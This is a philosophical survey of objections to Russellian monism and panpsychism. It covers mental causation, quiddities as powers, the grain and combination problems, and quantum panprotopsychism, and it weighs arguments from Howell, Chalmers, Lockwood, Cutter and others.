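The quiddity R has the same phenomenal character in worlds w₁ and w₂, but it gives particles different powers. In w₃, R and G have different phenomenal characters but give particles the same powers. Howell infers that one aspect of R accounts for its phenomenal character and another for the powers it gives. The second aspect is enough to cause every physical effect, so the first is "just along for the causal ride". Similarly, a red brick may break a window, but not because it is red. If Howell is right, the person with the headache would have reached for the aspirin even if the quiddities in their brain had made up a tickle. The same reasoning applies to protophenomenal quiddities.

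One might object that there is only one property here, so nothing competes with it. Montessori argues in *On Russellian Monism and Mental Causation* that Russellian monism can accommodate mental causation as long as it insists strictly on monism. Howell allows that R may be a single property, but replies that a single property can resemble others in more than one respect, and we can still ask which respect matters to its effects. He also considers the analogy that Barack Obama did not lack the powers of the presidency just because Mitt Romney could have held them instead. Howell answers that Obama had those powers because he was president, not because he was Obama.

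According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawthorne and later Alter and Coleman reply that causes do not generally necessitate their effects. Striking a match causes it to light, even though it might not under different laws of nature. Likewise, R could be what makes particles repel one another in w₁ even if it does something else in w₂.

This deals with w₂ but not so easily with w₃, where two different qualities have the same effect under the same laws. Different things can each cause the same effect, as arsenic and cyanide both cause death. But a chemist can explain how each poison kills from its properties, whereas nothing about phenomenal redness explains why particles that have it should repel one another. Russellian monists began from the idea that a disposition needs something to explain it, so Howell asks why, if no explanation is available, we should not say that the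 particles simply repel one another without any quiddity.

Russellian monists can answer that explanations have to stop somewhere. If every ground must have a further feature that explains how it grounds anything, that feature will need another, and no ground will ever be enough. Howell's challenge therefore does not refute quiddities, but it does show that Russellian monists cannot dismiss ungrounded dispositions merely for being unexplained.

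### Quiddities as powers

Other Russellian monists, among them Mørch and Gundersen, deny that a quiddity could have had a different role. They think quiddities are powers that have their effects essentially but, unlike Bird's powers, also have a character of their own. If so, R could not exist without making particles repel one another, and w₂ is impossible. Pain is the example that best supports this view. It is hard to see how something could feel like agony and yet by its own nature make the sufferer want more of it. The connection between phenomenal redness and negative charge is much less obvious.

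Howell accepts that his argument might not apply to a necessary connection of this kind. But such a connection also rules out Lewis's exchange. If Q₁ makes things attract one another wherever it occurs, it cannot take over the charge role, so case 2 is impossible.

How much else this rules out depends on whether the quiddity necessitates the role or the role necessitates the quiddity. If each quiddity necessitates its role, Q₁ and Q₂ cannot trade places, but a third quiddity, Q₃, might fill the mass role equally well. Structure would still not determine which quiddity fills a role, and a structural zombie world could still be possible. But Q₁ and Q₃ would have exactly the same effects, so Howell could ask again whether their different characters contribute anything.

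The Russellian monist could rule out such exchanges by adding that each role has only one possible filler. Physical structure would then fix the quiddities, and the two together would fix all our experiences, so structural zombies would be impossible. It might still be impossible for anyone to derive experience from structure, but structure would necessitate experience, as many ordinary physicalists already believe.

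Howell raises a further problem for the view that quiddities are powers. Most people become Russellian monists because they find zombies conceivable, that is, a world physically like ours but without experience, and infer that such a world is possible. But it also seems conceivable that phenomenal redness could occur in something that repels nothing, and Descartes thought he could conceive of his mind without any body. Someone who holds that quiddities are powers has to reject the inference from conceivability to possibility, or say that these scenarios only seem conceivable. Traditional physicalists say the same about zombies, and dualists could also use necessary connections to give experience a role in causing behaviour. A defender might reply that pain without any tendency to avoid it becomes harder to conceive the more we think about it, while zombies do not. That difference would support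 the view only for experiences like pain.

William Robinson and Lok-Chi Chan argue that even if every quiddity has effects, a conscious experience does not inherit the effects of the quiddities that make it up. When someone reaches for an aspirin, each particle in their brain moves because of its own quiddity and those of the particles around it. These small effects seem to add up to the arm's movement whether or not the quiddities also make up a headache.

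The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that this is a general puzzle about wholes and parts, with no special bearing on consciousness. The atoms in a brick are enough to break a window, but we still say that the brick broke it, because the brick is nothing over and above those atoms in that arrangement. The comparison holds if a headache is related to its quiddities as a brick is to its atoms. Anyone who knew where all the atoms were and how they held together could work out that there was a brick and that it would break the window, but nobody can yet work out in this way how quiddities make up a headache.

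## Can intrinsic natures and structure together account for a whole experience?

Russellian monists have to explain how the intrinsic natures of countless particles could add up to one headache, felt by one person. Most of them think that experience depends on how these natures are arranged as well as on the natures themselves, so they can also appeal to structure. But the arrangement of matter in a brain looks very unlike anything people find in their experience, and it is hard to see how arranging these natures in any way could guarantee that someone feels something.

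### The grain problem

When someone looks at an evenly lit red wall, the red seems smooth. Every part of the wall looks red, however small. The brain process that goes with this experience consists of activity in separate cells, which are made of molecules and ions in constant motion. If the experience is that process, why does it seem smooth? Philosophers call this the grain problem and usually credit it to Wilfrid Sellars, who discussed it in 1965.

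The problem threatens any claim that a single experience is isomorphic to the brain activity beneath it. Suppose someone sees an unbroken line, which has a point between any two of its points, and the line corresponds to a row of active neurons. An isomorphism would pair two neighbouring neurons with two points on the line. Any point between those two would then have to be paired with a neuron between the neighbours, but there isn't one. So no pairing of points with neurons can preserve betweenness.

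The proof assumes that the experienced line contains infinitely many points. But the line may seem unbroken only because the brain does not register any gaps. If the person can tell apart only a few thousand positions, the experienced line may have only that many elements, and a row of neurons could match it. *Sellars' Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes* describes a related complaint from critics who reject Sellars' wider argument because it relies on a "dubious and dogmatic appeal to the homogeneity of color". The paper defends Sellars by arguing that homogeneity is a necessary condition of any possible experience.

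Smoothness aside, the structures still seem not to match. In *The Grain Problem*, Lockwood points out that arrangement in three-dimensional space is central to everything physical, including the brain. People experience a visual field, a space of sounds and a space of bodily sensations, but each of these represents part of the outside world, and no single experienced space contains them all the way the skull contains the brain. The materials also seem not to match, because neurons in the visual cortex are much like those in the auditory cortex, yet seeing a flash is nothing like hearing a bang.

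In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers turns the mismatch into an argument against Russellian panpsychism. He lists four claims that appear inconsistent.

1. The structure of the experiences of particles is isomorphic to microphysical structure.
2. The structure of the particles' experiences constitutes the structure of human experience.
3. Microphysical structure constitutes the larger structure of the brain.
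4. The structure of human experience is not isomorphic to the larger structure of the brain.

Russellian panpsychists seem committed to the first two claims, and the third is widely accepted. But if the ingredients match on both sides, the results should match too, which contradicts the fourth claim. Panprotopsychists face the same argument, with protophenomenal properties in place of the particles' experiences. Chalmers considers it one of the more powerful objections to both views, although it has received little attention.

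The claims conflict only if matching parts must form matching wholes, which is open to doubt. The same cells make up many larger structures. We can describe a brain by its anatomy, its wiring or the timing of its activity, and these descriptions need not be isomorphic. The fourth claim may be true of the brain's anatomy but false of another structure made of the same particles.

### Coarser descriptions and hidden detail

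This suggests looking for a match at a coarser level. Describing a cup of tea as 60 degrees, for example, ignores the many different speeds at which its molecules move. Perhaps the smooth patch of red corresponds to a similar large-scale feature of brain activity.

Functionalists can describe an experience without mentioning ions, just as we describe a computer program without mentioning circuits. Russellian monists cannot rely on this comparison so easily. Lockwood, following Russell, believes that in experience people are directly aware of the intrinsic nature of part of their own brain. A newspaper photograph made of black dots shows smooth greys from a distance because the eye loses detail. But if nothing lies between people and the nature of their brain activity, Lockwood sees no stage at which the detail could be lost.

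Grover Maxwell proposed that the structure of experience matches "middle-sized" physical structure, somewhere between particles and everyday objects. Lockwood objects that if middle-sized structure is only microstructure described coarsely, as temperature is, we still don't know why people are aware of the coarse structure and not the fine. A new quality emerging at the middle level would have to be smooth even though its source is not. For example, separate centres of electrical activity arranged in a ring would have to produce an unbroken circular field around them. No known field behaves like this, and Lockwood thinks quantum mechanics rules out such a field.

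The good match between colour space and the visual area V4 concerns how experiences of different colours resemble one another, so it does not explain why a single patch of one colour seems to have no grain.

Another reply is that the detail is there but people miss it when they introspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Leibnizian underrepresentation thesis, and Pereboom has defended it. A taste can seem simple even if it combines sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. Phenomenal blue might similarly consist of a great many quiddities that people do not notice when they attend to it.

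The taste example shows that something can seem simple without being simple. It is weaker as a model for quiddities, because cooks can learn to pick out the sourness in a sauce, whereas no amount of practice would reveal the parts of phenomenal blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the reply shows only that introspection does not rule out hidden constituents. It doesn't explain how they would produce the look of blue.

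The reply also conflicts with revelation, the thesis that introspection reveals the nature of experience. Many opponents of physicalism are drawn to this thesis because it explains why they trust their sense that pain could not be merely physical. Chalmers sets out the conflict as follows.

1. Introspection reveals the nature of consciousness.
2. If constitutive panpsychism is true, a vast array of tiny experiences constitutes each human experience.
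3. Whatever constitutes consciousness is part of its nature.
4. Introspection does not reveal a vast array of tiny experiences.
5. So constitutive panpsychism is false.

Constitutive panpsychism is the view that human experiences are grounded in the experiences of particles. Chalmers would reject the third premise, because introspection may reveal what pain is without revealing what constitutes a particular pain, just as knowing what a table is does not tell us whether a particular one is made of oak. Cutter (2019), in *Against the Middle Ground*, replies that anyone who fully knows what a table is knows that being a table depends on having other features, such as a certain shape. If pain also depends on something more basic, full knowledge of its nature should include that fact, yet we find no hint of it in introspection. Russellian monists who accept revelation therefore put their own account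 of pain in doubt, but if they reject it, physicalists can say that introspection also fails to reveal that pain is a physical state.

### A hundred feelings and one more

Even if the structures could be matched, a problem that William James described in 1890 would remain. He imagined giving twelve men one word each of a sentence and telling them to think of their words as hard as they could. However close together they stood, nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence. Similarly, if we collect a hundred feelings, each remains "shut in its own skin", and a hundred-and-first feeling that belonged to the group would be a completely new fact. William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995.

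Chalmers divides the combination problem according to three features of experience: it has a subject, a particular quality, and a complex structure. The subject combination problem is how tiny subjects of experience could make up a larger one. The quality combination problem is how the qualities of particles could yield the look of red or the smell of coffee. The structure combination problem includes the mismatch between the structure of experience and the structure of the brain. A proposal that solves one of these problems may not solve the others, and solutions to different problems may be incompatible.

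Philip Goff gave James's point about subjects an especially sharp form in 2009. Chalmers states the resulting subject-summing argument in two premises.

1. If constitutive panpsychism is true, then the existence of a number of tiny subjects with certain experiences necessitates the existence of a further, larger subject.
2. The existence of some subjects with certain experiences never necessitates the existence of a further subject.
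3. So constitutive panpsychism is false.

A panpsychist might object that the larger subject also depends on how the tiny subjects are arranged. The argument can allow for this by adding all the microphysical truths to both premises. The second premise is then less obvious, since arrangement often makes a difference. For example, twelve balls necessitate a pyramid only if they are stacked in the right way. But we can see why balls stacked that way must form a pyramid, whereas we seem able to conceive of any group of subjects, in any arrangement, without a further subject. Panpsychists could deny that conceiving of this shows it is possible, but most of them rejected physicalism because they inferred from the conceivability of zombies that zombies are possible, so they cannot easily reject the same inference here.

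Panprotopsychists avoid the argument as stated because they do not believe in tiny subjects, but they have to explain how things that are not subjects could make up a subject. Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, thinks this puts them in a much better position. He takes the basic ingredients of the world to be qualities like those people experience, except that nobody is experiencing them, so no subjects have to merge. But his view allows for unexperienced redness, so he has to explain what turns it into someone's experience of red.

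The quality problem arises because physics describes only a few fundamental properties, such as mass and charge. If one quality underlies each of them, everything anyone sees, hears, smells or feels has to come from those few qualities. Lockwood compares this to painting a Turner sunset in black and white. Adding richer basic qualities creates a new difficulty, which he takes from the philosopher John Foster. If the particles in the visual cortex have a trace of colour, so do particles of the same kind in the auditory cortex, and we then need to explain why people do not hear in colour.

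Chalmers considers the argument from the palette inconclusive because a few very general qualities might generate all the others, just as a few physical properties generate all the rest. This is possible, but physicists can explain how a few kinds of particle make up many kinds of substance, and nobody has a comparable theory for qualities.

In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici argues that other theories have similar problems. For example, everyone has to explain how experiences of sight and sound combine into one unified experience, and how new quality spaces arise. Mendelovici suggests that we do not know some key facts about how mental things combine. This is a fair defence against critics who treat combination as a problem only for panpsychism, but it does not fully answer the subject-summing argument, because physicalists do not have to make one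 subject out of many.

### Emergence, fusion and the universe as a subject

Some panpsychists accept that the experiences of particles do not constitute human experience. They think that a new subject emerges, by a law of nature, when particles are suitably organised. On this view nothing has to combine, so the subject-summing argument does not apply. But Chalmers points out that a person's headache is then a fundamental addition to the world, and if microphysical causes are enough to move the arm towards the aspirin, the headache again plays no part in causing the movement. Emergence also weakens the case for panpsychism. As Lockwood observes, unknown laws could connect experience directly with the familiar physical properties of particles, so human consciousness does not imply that electrons are even slightly conscious.

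Hedda Hassel Mørch has tried to keep emergence while allowing experience to have effects. According to Chalmers, she holds that a person's experience is the intrinsic nature of a larger physical system, which is more fundamental than its parts and has the real causal power. On this fusion view, the experience of the whole replaces the experiences of the parts. This explains why a headache does not feel like billions of separate experiences, and why it can affect behaviour. But the view assumes that the same kind of particle can have causal powers of its own in a stone but not in a brain. Either particles behave differently in brains, for which physicists have no evidence, or the whole moves them exactly as they would have moved anyway, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

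A third approach starts with the universe. In Goff's later theory, a version of cosmopsychism, the universe as a whole is the basic subject, and human subjects depend on it. This fits well with the idea that the universe, rather than its particles, is the fundamental physical thing. But it reverses the problem, because cosmopsychists have to explain how one subject could give rise to many. Suppose Ann has toothache while Ben enjoys a song. If the universe has both experiences together, Ann's state of mind as a whole is not simply a piece of the universe's, because she feels the toothache without the song. Chalmers thinks dividing a subject is just as hard as combining subjects. Cutter adds that we can conceive of a conscious universe that contains no other subject, so the subject-summing argument also applies when we start with one subject instead of many.

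Atmanspacher's decompositional monism also begins with a whole, but his neutral reality is not a subject, so he avoids the cosmopsychist's problem of explaining how a conscious whole splits. Like panprotopsychists, though, he has to explain how a subject arises from something without experience.

Panpsychists could also deny that people are composite subjects. Leibniz's theory suggests that each person is a single simple thing, which a panpsychist might identify with one quark in the brain. No subjects would then need to combine. But quarks are much alike, so the brain would contain a vast number of subjects with the same experience. Chalmers also doubts that anything so simple could have experiences as complex as ours.

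### Entangled brains

Quantum mechanics attracts people who work on these problems because a whole in quantum mechanics is not always the sum of its parts. Lockwood uses it to answer the grain problem. Physicists can describe a quantum system using different sets of observables, or quantities they could measure. Roughly speaking, Erwin Schrödinger's version of the theory is based on position and Werner Heisenberg's on energy, and the two are equivalent. No one set is the correct one. Lockwood proposes that consciousness has its own preferred set of observables, defined on part of the brain, and that each state of awareness corresponds to a set of values for them. On this view, a smooth patch of red is not a blurred picture of particles, because the level of particles is not privileged.

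If this is right, experience can seem unlike a neuroscientist's description without either being mistaken. Lockwood offers the proposal only as a hint towards a solution, and it depends on there being a preferred set of observables for consciousness. He does not identify that set or explain why it is preferred. Physicists can calculate Heisenberg's description from Schrödinger's, but a change of observables would not tell Mary what red looks like, because nobody can calculate that from either description.

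In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* (2024), the physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin apply quantum mechanics to the combination problem. They argue that it arises because philosophers assume, as in classical physics, that the state of a whole consists of the states of its parts. They compare the singlet, ↑↓ − ↓↑, which is the entangled pair in Atmanspacher's model, with one of the triplet states, ↑↓ + ↓↑, where the arrows mean up and down along a vertical axis.

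| State of the pair | Either particle alone, in any direction | Both measured vertically | Both measured along the same horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ↑↓ − ↓↑ | each result half the time | opposite | opposite |
| ↑↓ + ↓↑ | each result half the time | opposite | same |

Measuring only one of the particles would never reveal which state the pair was in, so the pair has properties that do not follow from the states of its parts. Gambini and Pullin suggest that an experience might likewise belong to an entangled system in the brain without keeping any trace of the qualities of that system's parts. This would explain why a patch of red does not seem grainy.

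Gambini and Pullin also believe that entanglement solves the palette problem. Describing N classical particles takes 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its velocity, whereas describing N entangled spins takes about 2ᴺ. Ten classical particles therefore require 60 numbers and ten spins about a thousand, while a hundred spins require about 10³⁰. They conclude that the brain could have enough properties to account for every emotion and perception.

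This gives the brain plenty of different states, but the palette problem is about different kinds of quality. A hundred light switches also have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and a black-and-white screen can show a huge number of pictures, none of them containing yellow. Entangled states differ from switch settings because they are not made up of separate states of the parts. The whole therefore has new physical properties, but nothing in the mathematics implies that one of them is the look of yellow.

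The 2024 paper leaves open how things without subjectivity become subjects. Gambini and Pullin take up this question in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) and *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025). They adapt Alfred North Whitehead's concept of prehension, a primitive way in which one thing takes account of another. A quantum system has a prehension from the event that puts it in a certain state until it produces an event in another system. They call such a system a proto-subject. Gambini and Pullin argue that two proto-subjects lose their individuality when they become entangled, and that a single new proto-subject replaces them.

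This version of fusion has an advantage over Mørch's because physics gives independent grounds for treating an entangled pair as one system. If experience is the inner aspect of the whole system's state, it can also share in that system's effects. But the subject-summing argument would still apply to the inner aspect. Quantum mechanics implies that entangled particles have a joint state, but it is a further assumption that this state has one subject.

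The physics is also uncertain. The proposal needs entanglement that spans much of the brain and lasts long enough to influence neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that interactions with the surroundings would destroy entanglement in a brain much faster than neurons fire. Gambini and Pullin reply that some biological processes, such as photosynthesis, seem to use quantum effects, and they favour a model by the physicist Matthew Fisher. In Fisher's model, the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms stay entangled inside clusters called Posner molecules, whose breakup affects neurons. His evidence includes a report that two isotopes of lithium, which are chemically alike but differ in nuclear spin, have opposite effects on rats. But the isotopes also differ in mass by about a sixth, so spin may not be the cause.

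Chalmers raises a related problem about where an entangled system ends. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, only the whole universe counts as one system. Entanglement in the brain breaks down because the brain becomes entangled with its surroundings. If entanglement merges subjects, we might expect a person to merge with the air in the room. Gambini and Pullin can answer that events keep ending old states and starting new ones, but physicists disagree about when, or whether, such events occur.

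### Zombies and Mary again

Critics argue that the reasoning used to reject physicalism also counts against Russellian monism. Chalmers describes a panpsychist zombie, whose particles have the same physical properties and the same tiny experiences as a person's, but who feels nothing itself. If we can conceive of any group of subjects, however arranged, without a further subject, we can conceive of such a zombie. He also imagines that Mary, still in her black-and-white room, learns what it is like to be a quark or a photon, perhaps by being given those experiences. It seems she might still not know what red looks like. Chalmers finds the argument about Mary inconclusive because we know so little about the experiences of particles. If we understood them, we might see how they yield the experience of red.

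Cutter argues that Russellian monists cannot appeal to ignorance in this way, because physicalists could have done the same. Nobody knows all the physical truths about the brain either, but people who rely on the zombie argument are confident that no undiscovered physical truth would imply experience, because they think they know what kind of truth it would be. In the same way, we can know that no fact about the shape of a cup implies that it is yellow, even if we have never measured the cup. Cutter proposes three similar principles that count against Russellian monism.

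| Gap | What we supposedly cannot derive | What we cannot derive it from |
|---|---|---|
| Subject/subject | The existence of a further subject | The experiences and arrangement of other subjects |
| Low-level/high-level | That a whole is conscious | The intrinsic properties and arrangement of its parts |
| Non-yellow/yellow | That someone has a sensation of yellow | Truths that do not explicitly involve that sensation |

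The subject/subject gap is a problem only for panpsychists, but the low-level/high-level gap is a problem for panprotopsychists too. The non-yellow/yellow gap would also be a problem for both, unless electrons have sensations of yellow. Not every property of a whole gives rise to a gap, though. For example, we can derive the shape of a wall from the shapes and positions of its bricks.

Cutter claims only that these three principles are about as plausible as the zombie argument's principle that no truth about structure implies a truth about experience. Russellian monists can reply that they have a reason to accept the zombie argument's principle, since only more structure seems to follow from structure, but no comparable reason to accept the other three. This is a good reply if the reasoning about structure is sound, but Stoljar has raised serious objections to that reasoning. Without it,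 the choice between the principles rests on intuition, and the intuitions seem about equally strong.

The gap between non-yellow qualities and yellow may be less general than it looks. Someone who had seen red and yellow but never orange might be able to work out roughly what orange looks like. Perhaps yellow is related to unknown qualities as orange is to red and yellow. Yellow does not look like a mixture, but the Leibnizian reply is that appearances can mislead about this. This hope is coherent, but it requires introspection to be wrong about one of the things people feel surest of.

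Cutter also reverses the conceivability argument by imagining a ghost with all of someone's experiences but no body or parts. Maxwell identified pain with the firing of C-fibres, which nothing without parts could have. If a ghost in pain is conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then Maxwell's identity is false. A Russellian monist who thinks that quiddities merely ground pain can allow that ghosts are possible, since something else might ground their pain. But a ghost has no parts whose natures could ground its pain, so the pain would apparently have to be fundamental.

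Mendelow argues against Pereboom's version of Russellian monism without relying on what anyone can conceive. Intrinsic properties concern only the things that have them. If twelve balls are round, it does not follow that anything exists besides the balls and their parts. Pereboom takes quiddities to be intrinsic properties of particles. A person is something other than their particles, so the particles' quiddities cannot by themselves necessitate the person's experiences. This restriction is useful, but most Russellian monists can accept it and add that the arrangement of the particles also matters.

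Mendelow therefore argues that adding absolutely intrinsic properties to structure does not help either. A real brick is solid because of relations among its particles, while a brick made of perfectly solid atoms would be solid partly because of the atoms' absolutely intrinsic solidity. Both bricks would stop a hand from passing through, so being absolutely intrinsic makes no obvious difference to what solidity can do. If some absolutely intrinsic properties can produce experience, they must have a further feature that explains this, and Mendelow sees no reason why properties grounded in relations could not have it too.

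The argument shows that being absolutely intrinsic does not explain experience, just as being a mammal does not explain how whales swim. It does not refute Pereboom, who needs only some absolutely intrinsic properties to have the right character. He also has a reason to deny that properties grounded in relations could have that character. If they did, structure would necessitate experience, and the zombie argument is supposed to show that it does not. Pereboom's defence therefore depends on the zombie argument, and Cutter's gaps are a problem for anyone who relies on that argument.

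Alter replies on behalf of panprotopsychism that the colourless language of science may be unable to convey every protophenomenal truth. This answers the argument about Mary's lectures, but not Cutter's or Mendelow's arguments, which do not depend on what a textbook could convey. If Cutter is right, even someone who knew every protophenomenal truth could not derive the look of yellow.

Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, argue that a protophenomenal property is the property it is because of its own intrinsic nature, not its role in producing experience. One of their examples is Coleman's unexperienced qualities, which science cannot convey but which could make up experience. If redness is such a quality, Mary could not learn what it is from black-and-white books, but someone who did know what it is would know most of what there is to know about the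 look of red. Cutter replies that the theory would then need electrons that are literally yellow. Coleman could say that electrons have other qualities, which combine to make yellow, but he would then have to explain how they combine, which is the palette problem again.
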